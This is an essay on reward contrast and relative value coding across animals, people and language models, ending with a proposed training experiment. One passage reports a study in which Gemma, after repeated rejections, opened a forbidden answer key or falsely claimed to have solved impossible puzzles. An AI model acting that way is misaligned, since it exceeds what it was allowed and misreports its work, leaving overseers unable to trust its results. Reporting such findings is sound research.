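Papini suggests that rats may find it hard to anticipate exactly how sweet a solution will be. Rats in the runway ran faster for strong sugar than for weak, but that could reflect a stronger habit instead of a specific expectation. Papini's test is to give one group strong, weak and strong sugar on successive runs, and another group strong, weak and weak. If the first group runs faster to the weak sugar in the middle, it must be anticipating the strength of the next solution, and Papini's suggestion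 would be wrong.

Brain damage can also remove one effect without the other. In studies that Papini reviews, damage to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, removed contrast from the last stretch of a runway but not from drinking. Damage to an area of the thalamus that handles taste removed contrast from drinking but not from the runway. Contrast in running and drinking therefore depends on at least partly different brain systems, even though both follow a cut in an expected reward.

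### Can procedure explain the missing contrast?

These results suggest that animals can learn from prediction errors without showing contrast. The case is strongest for rats, because blocking and overexpectation give separate evidence that they learn from prediction errors, yet rats running for sugar adjust to a cut in reward much as the simple rule does. The case is weaker for goldfish, toads and turtles, because their responding would also decline gradually if rewards strengthened habits without any comparison with expectation.

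Defenders of a closer link can reply that many experiments were poorly suited to finding contrast. If psychologists had tested rats only by making them run for sugar, they might have concluded that rats don't show contrast. Most experiments with birds have likewise measured how quickly the animal reaches its food, but the starlings showed contrast after reaching it. The size of the cut in reward, the time between trials and earlier experience of the poorer food may also affect whether contrast appears.

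This reply fits the chickens fairly well, because their two foods differed only in flavour. It fits the toads less well, because they showed no contrast even in how much water they took up. In a later experiment with salt solutions, toads took up slightly less than controls after a cut in reward, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Goldfish have failed to show contrast both in tasks where they work for food and in tasks that measure eating.

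Publication practices can also make contrast look more common than it is. Papini thinks journals probably rejected many experiments that found no contrast because editors took them for null results. Researchers also disagree about some of the published experiments. Riemer, Ellis and colleagues count a 2007 experiment on fallow deer as evidence of contrast, while Papini cites it as one in which animals given different rewards behaved alike before and after the change.

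Davies and colleagues recommend measuring both approach and eating in more bird species, and using foods that differ in nutritional value. Such experiments might well find contrast in animals that now seem to lack it. We would then have to explain why those animals undershoot their controls as well as how they learn, because subtracting an expectation only brings the simple learner down to the level of its control.

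## Whether learners keep relative or absolute values

Contrast fades, but comparing rewards could also have a more lasting effect. If a learner stores an option's value as its difference from the alternatives presented with it, this relative value can keep guiding choices after the rewards stop, even between options the learner has never seen together.

Suppose a learner meets four options in two separate contexts. In the first, A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 8. In the second, C gives 2 and D gives 1. The learner soon picks A in the first context and C in the second, whether it has stored absolute rewards or relative values. A transfer test distinguishes the two by offering B and C together. A learner that stored absolute rewards chooses B. A learner that stored each reward's difference from its context's average (9 in the first, 1.5 in the second) has −1 for B and +0.5 for C, so it chooses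 C and receives 2 instead of 8.

| What the learner stores | A | B | C | D | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | B | A |
| Reward minus context average | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | C | A |
| That difference ÷ standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | C | No preference |
| Rank within the context | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | C | No preference |

The third row is GRPO's calculation for a group with equal numbers of both answers. With two options per context, this calculation leads to the same choices as memory for rank, so telling the two apart requires at least three options.

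The table assumes that the learner tries both options equally often. Once it always picks A and C, those two each have an advantage of 0 and B has −2. A learner that stored these advantages would still choose C over B.

A policy stores preferences rather than advantages, but the outcome can be similar. Suppose a softmax policy has one preference for each option, all starting at 0, and training applies the average update 100 times in each context with a step size of 0.1. The preferences end at about +1.75 for A, −1.75 for B, +1.35 for C and −1.35 for D. If the policy used these preferences to choose between B and C, it would pick C about 96% of the time. It would pick A over C only about 60% of the time, although A yields five times as much reward. The average updates, and therefore these results, would be the same without a baseline.

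In the earlier example, the learner whose reward fell from 10 to 2 stored the size of its reward because its simpler rule changed only the preference for the action taken. Under the fuller softmax rule, the preferences in each context always add up to 0, so their total doesn't depend on whether the context was rich or poor.

### People who prefer the worse option

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, had 28 people learn about abstract symbols shown in fixed pairs. In the gain pairs, one symbol won half a euro 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In the loss pairs, one symbol lost half a euro 25% of the time and the other 75% of the time. For half of the pairs, people also saw what the symbol they had rejected would have paid. After 24 trials with each pair, they took a transfer test in which they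 chose between symbols in every combination without seeing any results.

The weaker gain symbol was worth +12.5 cents on average, and the better loss symbol was worth −12.5 cents. Yet people chose the loss symbol more often in the test when they had seen the results of both the chosen and unchosen symbols during learning. They did not show this reversal for pairs where they had seen only the result of their own choice.

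Habit alone could not explain the test choices, because people had picked the better gain symbol and the better loss symbol about equally often during learning but preferred the gain symbol in the test. The researchers placed the stored values somewhere between absolute values and a record of past choices.

Their relative model, inspired by actor-critic and advantage learning, learns a value for each pair and subtracts it from every result before updating a symbol's value. The value of a loss pair is negative, so losing nothing counts as a gain. This explains why people learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to seek gains, even though avoiding a loss earns nothing. For pairs where people saw the results of both symbols, the fitted model valued the weaker gain symbol at −4.8 cents and the better loss symbol at +4.9 cents. It predicted the test choices much better than a model with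 absolute values.

In this model, the pair's value is an average over both symbols, regardless of which one the person usually picks. A critic's prediction, however, depends on the policy, so the model is related to the actor-critic but does not test it directly.

*Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues, 2019) reports the same reversal in two further groups of 18 people. One group chose the better loss symbol on 60% of the test trials in which it appeared, and the weaker gain symbol on 39% of the trials in which that one appeared. The other group's figures were 67% and 28%.

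*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) reports a preference reversal without any losses. In one experiment, people learned to choose the better symbol in each of two pairs. The symbols in one pair won 60% and 10% of the time, and those in the other won 80% and 70% of the time. People saw the results for both symbols on every trial. When the 60% and 80% symbols first appeared together, people preferred the 60% symbol.

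Two other tests support the same interpretation. When two symbols had both won 80% of the time, people preferred the one whose partner had won 20% over the one whose partner had won 60%. When a 70% symbol and a 50% symbol had each won 20 percentage points more often than their partners, people at first chose between them no better than chance and needed several trials to learn which was better. Weak attention to the rejected symbol could not explain these results, because its outcomes also influenced people's choices, and models that ignored or underweighted those outcomes predicted the first test choices badly.

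Klein and colleagues argued that policy-gradient learning could not explain their results either. A policy would have to learn each new pair from scratch, which could explain choices at chance but not a preference for the symbol with the poorer partner. This assumes the policy stores separate preferences for every pair. If it instead carries one preference per symbol into new pairs, as in the four-option example, it will favour the symbol with the poorer partner, because training pushes the preferences for unequal options further apart. The experiments therefore rule out a policy that carries nothing over to new pairs, but not one that carries over a preference for each symbol.

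However, an actor-critic that Klein and colleagues fitted to the data predicted the first test choices poorly, as did the relative model from Palminteri's study. The most successful model stored only the expected difference between the two results in a pair. This model requires both results on every trial, so it cannot explain how people learn when they see only the outcome of their own choice.

### Subtracting an average or rescaling to a range

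Subtracting a context's average value from each option's value doesn't change the gap between the options. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people also rescale that gap. They ran two experiments with 60 people in total, using pairs of options in which people could win or lose either one euro or ten cents, again with probabilities of 75% and 25%.

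In the transfer test, people chose the better ten-cent gain symbol on 71% of the trials in which it appeared, and the worse one-euro gain symbol on only 41%. The ten-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average and the other was worth 25. A learner that rescaled completely would count the better result in every pair as 1 and the worse result as 0, whatever the amounts. A learner with absolute values would have preferred the worse one-euro symbol. Neither model fitted, and the best description was a mixture:

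**value of a result = w × rescaled result + (1 − w) × actual result**

The weight w is 0 for a fully absolute learner and 1 for a fully relative one, and its average was about 0.5. At 0.5, winning a euro counts as 1 and winning ten cents counts as 0.55. The worse one-euro symbol is then worth 0.25 and the better ten-cent symbol about 0.41, which produces the reversal. The better one-euro symbol is worth 0.75, so learners still prefer it overall.

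Partial relative coding does not always reverse a choice. In the four-option example, a learner that gave equal weight to rewards and to their differences from the average would value B at 3.5 and C at 1.25, so it would correctly choose B.

The weight also depended on what people knew. It averaged 0.34 in the experiment where they saw only the result of their own choice, and 0.58 in the one where they saw both results for half of the pairs. The absolute model predicted choices better in the first 40 trials of a session, and the relative model in the last 40. People who could say afterwards that the symbols had come in fixed pairs, and how many, tended to have higher weights. Relative coding therefore seems to depend partly on working out which symbols belong to the same context.

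The largest of these studies, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023), tested 561 people in 11 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) People chose between two options that paid ten points or nothing in some pairs, and one point or nothing in others, and they saw the results of both options. They learned both kinds of pair equally well, choosing correctly about 80% of the time.

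In the critical test, people chose between a symbol with a 25% chance of ten points, worth 2.5 on average, and one with a 75% chance of one point, worth 0.75. They chose the better option only 33% of the time, and less than half the time in every country. When both symbols had a 75% chance of paying out, one giving ten points and the other one point, people chose the ten-point symbol 56% of the time. A fully relative learner would have chosen each half the time, so people had kept some absolute information, but not much, given that one option was worth ten times the other.

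Risk aversion does not explain the 33%. When the researchers told the same people the amounts and probabilities, they chose the better option in the critical pair about 60% of the time. Their attitudes to risk also differed between countries, but their choices after learning from experience did not detectably differ. People also tend to underweight rare events they learn about from experience, which could lead them to undervalue the 25% chance. Anlló and colleagues reply that this distortion would have to be much larger than usual, and would not explain why people learned the one-point pairs as well as the ten-point pairs.

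A simpler possibility is that people remembered which symbols usually won and paid little attention to the amounts. Because each pair had only two possible results, this is hard to distinguish from rescaling. But it cannot explain Klein's experiments, where every win was the same size and people preferred the symbol that had won less often.

Bavard and colleagues also tested whether people store absolute values and compare them in relative terms only when they choose. Such a model could explain why people did nearly as well with small stakes as with large ones. It could not explain why their choices in the transfer test reversed the correct order, because they would still have had that order in memory. The comparison apparently affects what people store, so it is more relevant to dispositions than an effect confined to the moment of choice would be.

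### Values that people keep but do not use

A learner that stores relative values can still recover the absolute values if it also stores each context's average and adds the two. In the four-option example, B's absolute value is −1 + 9 = 8 and C's is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so this learner would choose B over C.

People keep some record of the value of a context. Lebreton and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence after each choice during learning. When participants saw results only for the symbol they chose, the first group's average confidence was 6.9 out of 10 for gain pairs and 4.7 for loss pairs, although they chose about equally well in both. The second group showed the same pattern, even though they earned money for accurate ratings. The learned value of a pair helped explain these ratings. In the transfer test, however, the same people chose as if they lacked much of this information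 about the pairs' values.

An actor-critic divides the information in a similar way, with the value of the situation in the critic and the tendencies to act in the actor. If engineers delete the critic after training, they lose the value estimates needed to recover the absolute order of B and C. GRPO doesn't train a critic, so it leaves no such estimates either.

### Actor-critic and action-value learners

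Two studies of schizophrenia used transfer tests to separate actor-critic learning from Q-learning, which stores a value for each action. Both studies built on a 2012 experiment by James Gold and colleagues, in which choosing one symbol often won money and choosing another often avoided a loss. The two symbols should produce similar positive prediction errors, so a pure actor-critic learner would choose them equally often, while a Q-learner would prefer the one that won money. Patients with severe apathy showed no such preference, and Gold's group concluded that they had trouble representing expected value.

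Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2017), in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy*, repeated the test with 64 patients and 19 healthy people. Patients with severe apathy, patients with mild apathy and healthy controls all preferred the frequent winner, as Q-learning predicts. But all three groups preferred the frequent loss-avoider to a symbol that had occasionally won money and never lost any. An actor would make this choice, but a Q-learner would not, because the occasional winner had usually paid less than expected. The results again suggest a mixture of relative and absolute values, but did not reproduce the link with apathy.

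This reversal appeared even though people saw only the results of their own choices, which had not been enough to produce it in Palminteri's experiment. Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues had marked gain and loss pairs with green and red bars to make the task easier. The bars may have made the contexts obvious, so that people did not need to see both results.

Hernaus, Gold and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired Expected Value Computations Coupled With Overreliance on Stimulus-Response Learning in Schizophrenia*, defined context more broadly, as a whole block of trials. Participants learned pairs in which one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. Some of these pairs appeared in a block with easier pairs, where the better symbol won 90% of the time, and others in a block with harder pairs, where it won 60%. A critic that predicts the average reward of a block predicts less reward in the harder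 block, so a win there produces a larger prediction error. The actor should therefore come to prefer the 75% symbol from the harder block to the one from the easier block, while a Q-learner should value both equally.

The 36 healthy volunteers showed no preference between the two symbols. The 42 patients slightly preferred the one from the poorer block, but their choices did not differ reliably from the volunteers'. Each person chose directly between these symbols only about four times, so a small bias could have gone undetected. Healthy people showed clear effects in Klein's experiments, where the alternatives differed, but none here, where the alternatives were the same. This suggests that they judge an option mainly against its immediate alternatives. Comparing a response with its group mean is similarly narrow, unlike comparing it with a running average across a whole block.

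### Starlings and bumblebees

Animal experiments show that relative values can form without money, instructions or any choice during learning. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews two decades of such work with starlings. In a 2005 experiment, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to peck one signal for food when they were hungry and another when they had recently eaten. Both signals led to food after ten seconds. The birds later preferred the signal from their hungry sessions, whether or not they were hungry during the test. This preference changed when the experimenters lengthened the wait for food after that signal, so the birds also took the delay into account.

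Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010), in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, trained starlings on four signals, each followed by food after a delay. The delays were 5 and 10 seconds in one context and 10 and 20 seconds in the other. The birds met the signals one at a time during training, so they could not choose between them. In the transfer test, they preferred the 10-second signal that had been the better one in its context over the other 10-second signal.

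Two further tests showed that absolute delay also mattered. The birds preferred the 5-second signal to the 10-second signal when each had been the better one in its context. When the second context instead had delays of 14 and 28 seconds, they showed no preference between its 14-second signal and the 10-second signal from the first context. Having been the better signal in its context roughly offset the 14-second signal's four extra seconds of delay.

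The birds remembered the delays accurately. While they waited for food, they pecked fastest at about the time it was due, and this peak came at 10 seconds for both 10-second signals. They apparently also stored a separate value for each signal that depended on context, and they chose by that value. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013) replicated the context effect and predicted the birds' choices from how quickly they had responded to each signal when it appeared alone.

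Unlike the actions of a softmax policy, the starlings' signals never competed with one another during training, so their relative values must have come from something else, such as a comparison with what was usually available in that context. This is better evidence for an internal baseline than the human experiments provide, but it does not show that the baseline is simply subtracted.

Bumblebees seem to store less information about their options than starlings or people do. In *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options when comparing memories* (2022), Solvi, Zhou and colleagues trained bees on two pairs of coloured artificial flowers, then let them choose between flowers from different pairs. None of the flowers contained sugar during this test. Each of the first three experiments tested 40 bees.

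| Sugar in first pair | Sugar in second pair | Test | Bees' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 30% | 30% and 20% | 30% against 30% | The one that had been better in its pair |
| 45% and 30% | 15% and 10% | 30% against 15% | 15% |
| 45% and 30% | 30% and 5% | 45% against 30% | None |

The second experiment closely matches the choice between B and C. The third is evidence against the idea that bees remember plain differences in reward. The 30% flower had been 25 points better than its partner and the 45% flower only 15 points better, so a bee that stored reward minus the average should have preferred the 30% flower. A bee that stored sugar concentrations should have preferred the 45% flower. The bees preferred neither, and Solvi and colleagues concluded that they remembered only which flower had been better. Bees that stored differences rescaled to the range of each pair would also have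 shown no preference, so an experiment would need three or more flowers in each context to confirm that bees remember only rank.

Bees must detect absolute sugar concentrations to rank flowers, but they do not seem to retain this information for long. Bees that learned about a 45% flower and a 30% flower an hour apart showed no preference between them an hour later. When bees visited the two kinds of flower on alternate trips, a few minutes apart, they learned to prefer the sweeter one.

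Different species may show the same reversal in a transfer test through different mechanisms. Starlings combine relative and absolute values, people combine them in proportions that depend on feedback, and bumblebees seem to remember only how the options ranked. A reversal therefore does not indicate that the learner computes advantages.

### Where relative values help

Relative values can help an animal or person choose better in the context where they learned those values. Small differences are easier to learn when the learner does not judge them on a scale set by much larger rewards. In Bavard's experiments, people with more relative coding chose better when the stakes were ten cents, but worse in the transfer test. The weight w accounted for about 19% of the variation between people in the ten-cent choices and 42% in the transfer test.

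Starlings gain from judging a food item relative to its context when they must either take it or keep searching. In *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, Freidin and Kacelnik (2011) gave eight birds a rich context, with delays to food of 3 and 8 seconds, and a poor one, with delays of 13 and 35 seconds. A bird that took only the better item in each context would get food 17% faster than one that took everything. A bird should therefore reject an 8-second wait in the rich context but accept a 13-second wait in the poor one.

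In some sessions, a coloured light indicated which context the birds were in. The light made them more likely to correctly reject the 8-second item and accept the 13-second one. But when the experimenters offered these two items together, birds trained with the informative light showed no preference, while birds trained without it correctly preferred the shorter wait. Freidin and Kacelnik argue that wild starlings rarely meet two items at once, so better information about context probably helps them more than it harms them.

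Bumblebees' poor memory of sugar concentrations may also seldom harm them. Solvi and colleagues put all four kinds of flower in one arena, with a wall that kept the bees from seeing both pairs at once. The bees could fly between the two sides within minutes, and they learned to prefer the sweetest flower overall. A reversal occurs only if bees learn about flowers in separate contexts and later find them together, which may be unusual in a bee's life.

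### When a policy faces a new pairing

Training a language model with group means can keep contexts separate in this way. Suppose that in programming tasks a thorough test scores 10 and a clear explanation scores 8, while in casual conversation a joke scores 2 and a plain reply scores 1. Training makes explanations rarer in programming tasks and jokes more common in conversation. A user then asks a casual question about code, and the model has room for either an explanation or a joke.

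The explanation scored 8 in training and the joke scored 2, but training never compared the two. The policy's preferences may therefore be sound in both of the original contexts but unreliable in this one. If the scoring program simply grades programming tasks more leniently, the two scores are not on the same scale, and the policy has lost nothing by ignoring the difference. If the scores mean the same thing everywhere, the policy may have learned the wrong order.

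A language model does not carry a fixed preference for each behaviour into the new situation, so it will not necessarily favour the joke. Its response depends on how the network generalises from similar situations. The network might treat the request mainly as programming or mainly as conversation, and it might also draw on what it learned about useful answers before reinforcement learning. People in the transfer experiments had much less information, because they could judge the abstract symbols only by their past results. Their reversals show how preferences learned in one context can fail in another, but not how often this will happen in a language model.

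Training on mixed situations can provide the missing comparison. If a group contains one explanation with a score of 8 and one joke with a score of 2, their mean is 5, so the explanation's advantage is +3 before any rescaling. Similarly, Klein's participants learned to choose the better symbol after several trials with a new pair and its results. A policy's preferences can't be corrected this way if the new pairing first appears after training has ended.

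## Whether language models show the same effects

A transfer test is easy to give to a language model, because an experimenter can write the options and their past rewards into a prompt. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, used eight imaginary slot machines, which at first appeared only in four fixed pairs. The machines paid an average of 15 and 18 dollars in the first pair, 21 and 24 in the second, 27 and 30 in the third, and 33 and 36 in the fourth. The researchers told the models to win as much money as possible. Each pair came up five times, and after each choice the researchers added a line to the prompt with both machines' payouts. The model then chose between machines in all 28 possible pairs, with the 20 lines of results still in the prompt.

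Two of the four models learned the original pairs well. By the last round, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine about 99% of the time and Llama-2-70B about 82%. In the transfer test, however, GPT-4 Turbo chose the 21-dollar machine, the worse one in its pair, over the 18-dollar machine, the better one in its pair, in only 17% of runs. It could have found the right answer by averaging five numbers for each machine. Its choices still depended partly on the amounts, since it chose the 33-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one in 90% of runs.

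The researchers then varied the prompt. In one version, each line of results also showed how much more or less one machine had paid than the other. Another version listed every payout on its own line, so the pairs were harder to see. In a third, the model had to estimate each machine's payout before choosing. The table shows how often the models chose the machine that paid more.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, 18 or 21 | GPT-4 Turbo, 18 or 33 | Llama-2-70B, 18 or 21 | Llama-2-70B, 18 or 33 |
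|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of results | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Comparisons spelled out | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Each payout on its own line | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| Model estimates payouts first | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |

Spelling out the comparisons made both models worse, but asking for estimates nearly removed the bias. The prompts did not show which machines the models had chosen before, so the bias cannot come from repeating earlier choices.

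### More tasks and an untuned model

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) later extended the test to four models and five tasks from studies of people. In two of the five tasks, models given a plain list of results chose options that had usually been better in their original groups more often than an ideal chooser would. With comparisons spelled out, they did so in four tasks. The comparisons raised accuracy in the original groups from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%. People with more relative coding show a similar trade-off.

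The published version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), fitted a mixture of absolute and relative values to the models' choices. The average weight on relative values was 0.11 with the plain list and 0.26 with the comparisons. Bavard's human participants averaged about 0.5, but the comparison is rough because the two formulas rescale rewards differently. In one task, relative values weren't needed to explain the models' choices. The models seemed to learn about three times as much from results that supported their current preference as from results that went against it. That alone can favour the option that usually wins in each pair.

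A newer version of GPT-4 Turbo had the highest accuracy in the transfer test, about 85%, but Hayes and colleagues also judged it the most biased. In a smaller task with two pairs, it chose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar one only once in 57 runs.

All four models had been fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, so the researchers also tested gemma-7b, which had only been trained to predict text. With comparisons in the prompt, it chose the option with the higher relative value 91% of the time, whereas an ideal chooser would have done so 62.5% of the time. With the plain list, it chose that option 61% of the time, which is no sign of bias, but it had barely learned which machines were better.

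The researchers also looked for absolute and relative values in the activity of the 3,072 units in gemma-7b's last hidden layer. With the plain list, relative values helped predict the activity of 3% of the units, and absolute values helped predict 19%. With the comparisons, relative values helped predict 72% and absolute values 2%. The prompt therefore strongly affected which information was present just before the model answered. These results don't show that the network computed relative values itself, because the comparisons already stated them.

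### Why these results do not isolate the baseline

In these experiments, the payouts were only text in a prompt. No training algorithm converted them into advantages or updated the models' weights. The models learned in context, using information in the prompt to decide what to write next. Any effect of advantage-based training would have to come from earlier training on other tasks.

Gemma-7b developed its strong bias with spelled-out comparisons without any reinforcement learning, so that bias does not require a baseline. The bias with a plain list appeared only in fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning may have contributed to it. But these models also differed from gemma-7b in size and ability, which could also explain the difference.

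Human text is another possible source of the bias. People often write that one product is cheaper than another or that one team beat another, and a model that learns to predict such text may learn to favour whichever option did better in a comparison. GPT-4 Turbo's bias nearly disappeared when the payouts were on separate lines, which fits this explanation because the comparison was then less obvious.

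Experimenters can study how models borrow preferences from text by inventing one. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies of equal value and said that people preferred one. They tested whether the models adopted the preference, including when it would cost them money. Experimenters could study relative values in a similar way by training small models on text in which people always choose by absolute amount, then checking whether the bias toward relative values disappears.

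The layout of a prompt can also change ratings in ways that resemble an effect of valuation. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares ratings that models gave to outcomes one at a time, in sequence and all together. It notes that asking for all the ratings in one list may lead a model to spread them across the scale. That spread could look like contrast even if the other outcomes did not change how much the model valued each one.

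### Where the finding stands with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the slot-machine tests on the models of 2025 and 2026. The original results come from models that are far behind the best current ones, and Hayes and colleagues told them to answer without explaining their choice. Many current models reason at length before they answer. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for estimates nearly removed its bias, so a model that calculates each machine's average payout while reasoning might not show the bias at all.

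Some effects of context still persist when models reason. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) used 140,000 product choices to test whether cues that a purchase was for pleasure or for practical use changed what models bought. People pay more attention to quality when buying for pleasure and to price when buying for practical use. The cues substantially affected every model's choices. Sensitivity to context remained high in the most advanced models, and written reasoning sometimes increased it.

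But only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue produced the expected change in the weight a model gave to price or quality. Models may therefore arrive at human-like choices by a different process. The experiment also tested cues about a present purchase rather than past rewards, so it does not show whether newer models would still prefer the 18-dollar machine.

### Models that fail repeatedly

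Some recent experiments come closer to reproducing a rat's disappointment by repeatedly rejecting a model's answers. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and told them several times that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. The average for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations were rated at least 5, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

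The researchers also compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave each model the beginning of a reply and measured the frustration in its continuation. Before this training, the models were broadly similar. The training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo, so it can leave a lasting difference in how a model responds to failure. It usually combines several methods, and the researchers did not test which was responsible. A short further round of training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies reduced the share of Gemma's responses that were highly frustrated from 35% to 0.3%. This round used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on which reply in each pair is preferred and does not need a baseline.

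In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether rejection also changes what Gemma does. The model received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

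The matched control conversations in this experiment contained no rejections, so the difference may be a reaction to rejection itself rather than contrast. To test for contrast, an experimenter would have to approve one group's answers for several turns before rejecting them, and reject another group's answers from the start. The model would show contrast if rejection changed its behaviour more in the first group than in the second.

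The measures would also need careful interpretation. A model that opens an answer key after seven rejections may be frustrated in some functional sense, or it may have inferred that the permitted methods don't work. Similarly, a rat that slows down for a smaller meal could be disappointed or saving effort.

### Expectations inside the policy

On the motivational view, a policy needs expectations of its own to show contrast. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found signs of such expectations. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would solve a problem. The probe could predict this before the model had written any of its answer, and it was almost as accurate when it used less than 1% of the neurons.

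Xu and colleagues called these value neurons. Switching off the top 1% of them in one early layer at a time reduced accuracy on a maths test from 75% to 20%, averaged over four layers, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. They treat this as preliminary evidence, partly because some of the chosen neurons may simply be unusually active. They also found what they called dopamine neurons, whose activity rose when a step of reasoning unexpectedly improved the chance of success and fell when the model made a mistake.

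A policy can therefore contain something like an expectation even when the training program stores its baseline outside the policy. But this expectation is about whether the model will solve the current problem, not about the reward it is used to getting. The researchers also found the value neurons in several kinds of model, including the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and did not compare models trained with and without a baseline.

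*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* gives another reason not to attribute such effects to the baseline. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations, then extracted patterns of activity linked to reward and punishment. Adding the punishment pattern to a model's activity made it more uncertain, more likely to refuse requests and more likely to describe itself negatively. The effects largely persisted when the researchers trained on supervised examples instead, and the patterns had the same effects in models never trained on the maze. Reward appears to have strengthened a distinction the models had already learned from text, between things going well and things going badly.

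### Changing the reward during training

Other researchers have changed rewards while artificial agents were learning, but for different purposes. *Reward Centering* (2024) studies tasks that go on indefinitely and subtracts the average reward from every reward. Adding a constant to all of a task's rewards made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect the centred versions. A constant can cause trouble because it builds up in the agent's predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 10 points to every reward adds 10 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 1,000, to the value of every situation, so the learner has to find small differences between very large numbers.

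*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centring more widely. In simulated movement tasks, the average improvement in reward ranged from about 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm. Subtracting an average can greatly affect how well an agent learns in limited time. But these studies compare methods on the same task and include no unshifted controls.

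*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) comes closer to an animal experiment. A simulated agent chose between pressing a lever, which earned 1 point half of the time, and leisure, which always earned 0.1. After between 100 and 2,000 trials, the researchers stopped rewarding presses and raised the average reward for leisure to 0.6. They measured how often the agent still pressed after another 750 trials, to test whether longer training makes a habit more persistent. The experiment does not test contrast, because it has no control agent for which pressing was never rewarded.

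Some simulated animals show contrast because their designers built it in. The conditioning model in *Prediction Errors Drive UCS Revaluation and not Classical Conditioning* (2016) has a separate "contrast function" that adds an emotional reaction when the error is large enough. This agrees with the worked example of a cut from 10 to 2, where subtraction alone did not produce an undershoot.

Experiments with language models that learn from a prompt also leave the main question open. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on choices between two options and recommended changing the payoffs as a next step. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of learning under changing conditions, many papers on language-model agents do not report numerical rewards or include a comparison without memory. No published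 experiment appears to have cut a policy's reward during training and compared that policy with unshifted controls under different baselines.

### An experiment that would test for contrast

A suitable task needs a behaviour that increases with reward and can still decrease when the reward is small. Suppose a model answers questions and can check each answer any number of times. Its first answer is wrong half of the time, each check halves the chance of an error, and each check deducts 0.2 points. If a right answer earns 10 points, the best policy makes four checks. If it earns 2 points, the best policy makes two. A model switched from the 10-point reward to the 2-point reward would show contrast if it made, for example, one check instead of two.

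The experimenters would train identical copies of one policy, each with one of four baselines: zero, a running average of past rewards, a learned critic or a group mean. For each baseline, some copies would earn 10 points for a right answer at first and 2 later, while the controls would earn 2 throughout. The critic should be a separate network so that training it does not alter the policy. The group-mean method should not divide advantages by the standard deviation, because that would add a second difference between the methods.

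Half of the copies in each group should also have their recent rewards in the prompt. This would separate the effect of a baseline in the training program from the effect of a memory that the policy can use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) shows that a comparison of this general kind is practical. The study used 109 tasks and a model with nine billion parameters. It gave agents the same sequences of tasks and let them adapt through the prompt, weight updates, or both, but it did not cut their rewards.

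After the cut, the experimenters would count checks throughout training and save copies of the weights at regular intervals. They would later test these copies with the weights frozen, first with no information about rewards, then with a history in the prompt in which earlier right answers had earned either 10 points at first and 2 later, or 2 points every time. Three views of contrast lead to different predictions.

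| View | During training | With weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and machines share a learning rule that produces contrast | Fewer checks than controls with a running average or critic, until the baseline adjusts | Copies saved during the slump still make fewer checks |
| Contrast comes from motivation | Fewer checks than controls only if the policy can see or remember past rewards, whatever the baseline | The slump returns when the prompt contains a history of better rewards |
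| The baseline is a statistical aid | No slump caused by the baseline, given small steps and enough fresh answers | No difference between baselines |

The simple rule alone does not give the prediction in the first row, because it would lower checking only to the controls' level. Finding no drop below that level would therefore count against the claim that a rule shared by rats and models makes rats undershoot, but not against the claim that they share a rule.

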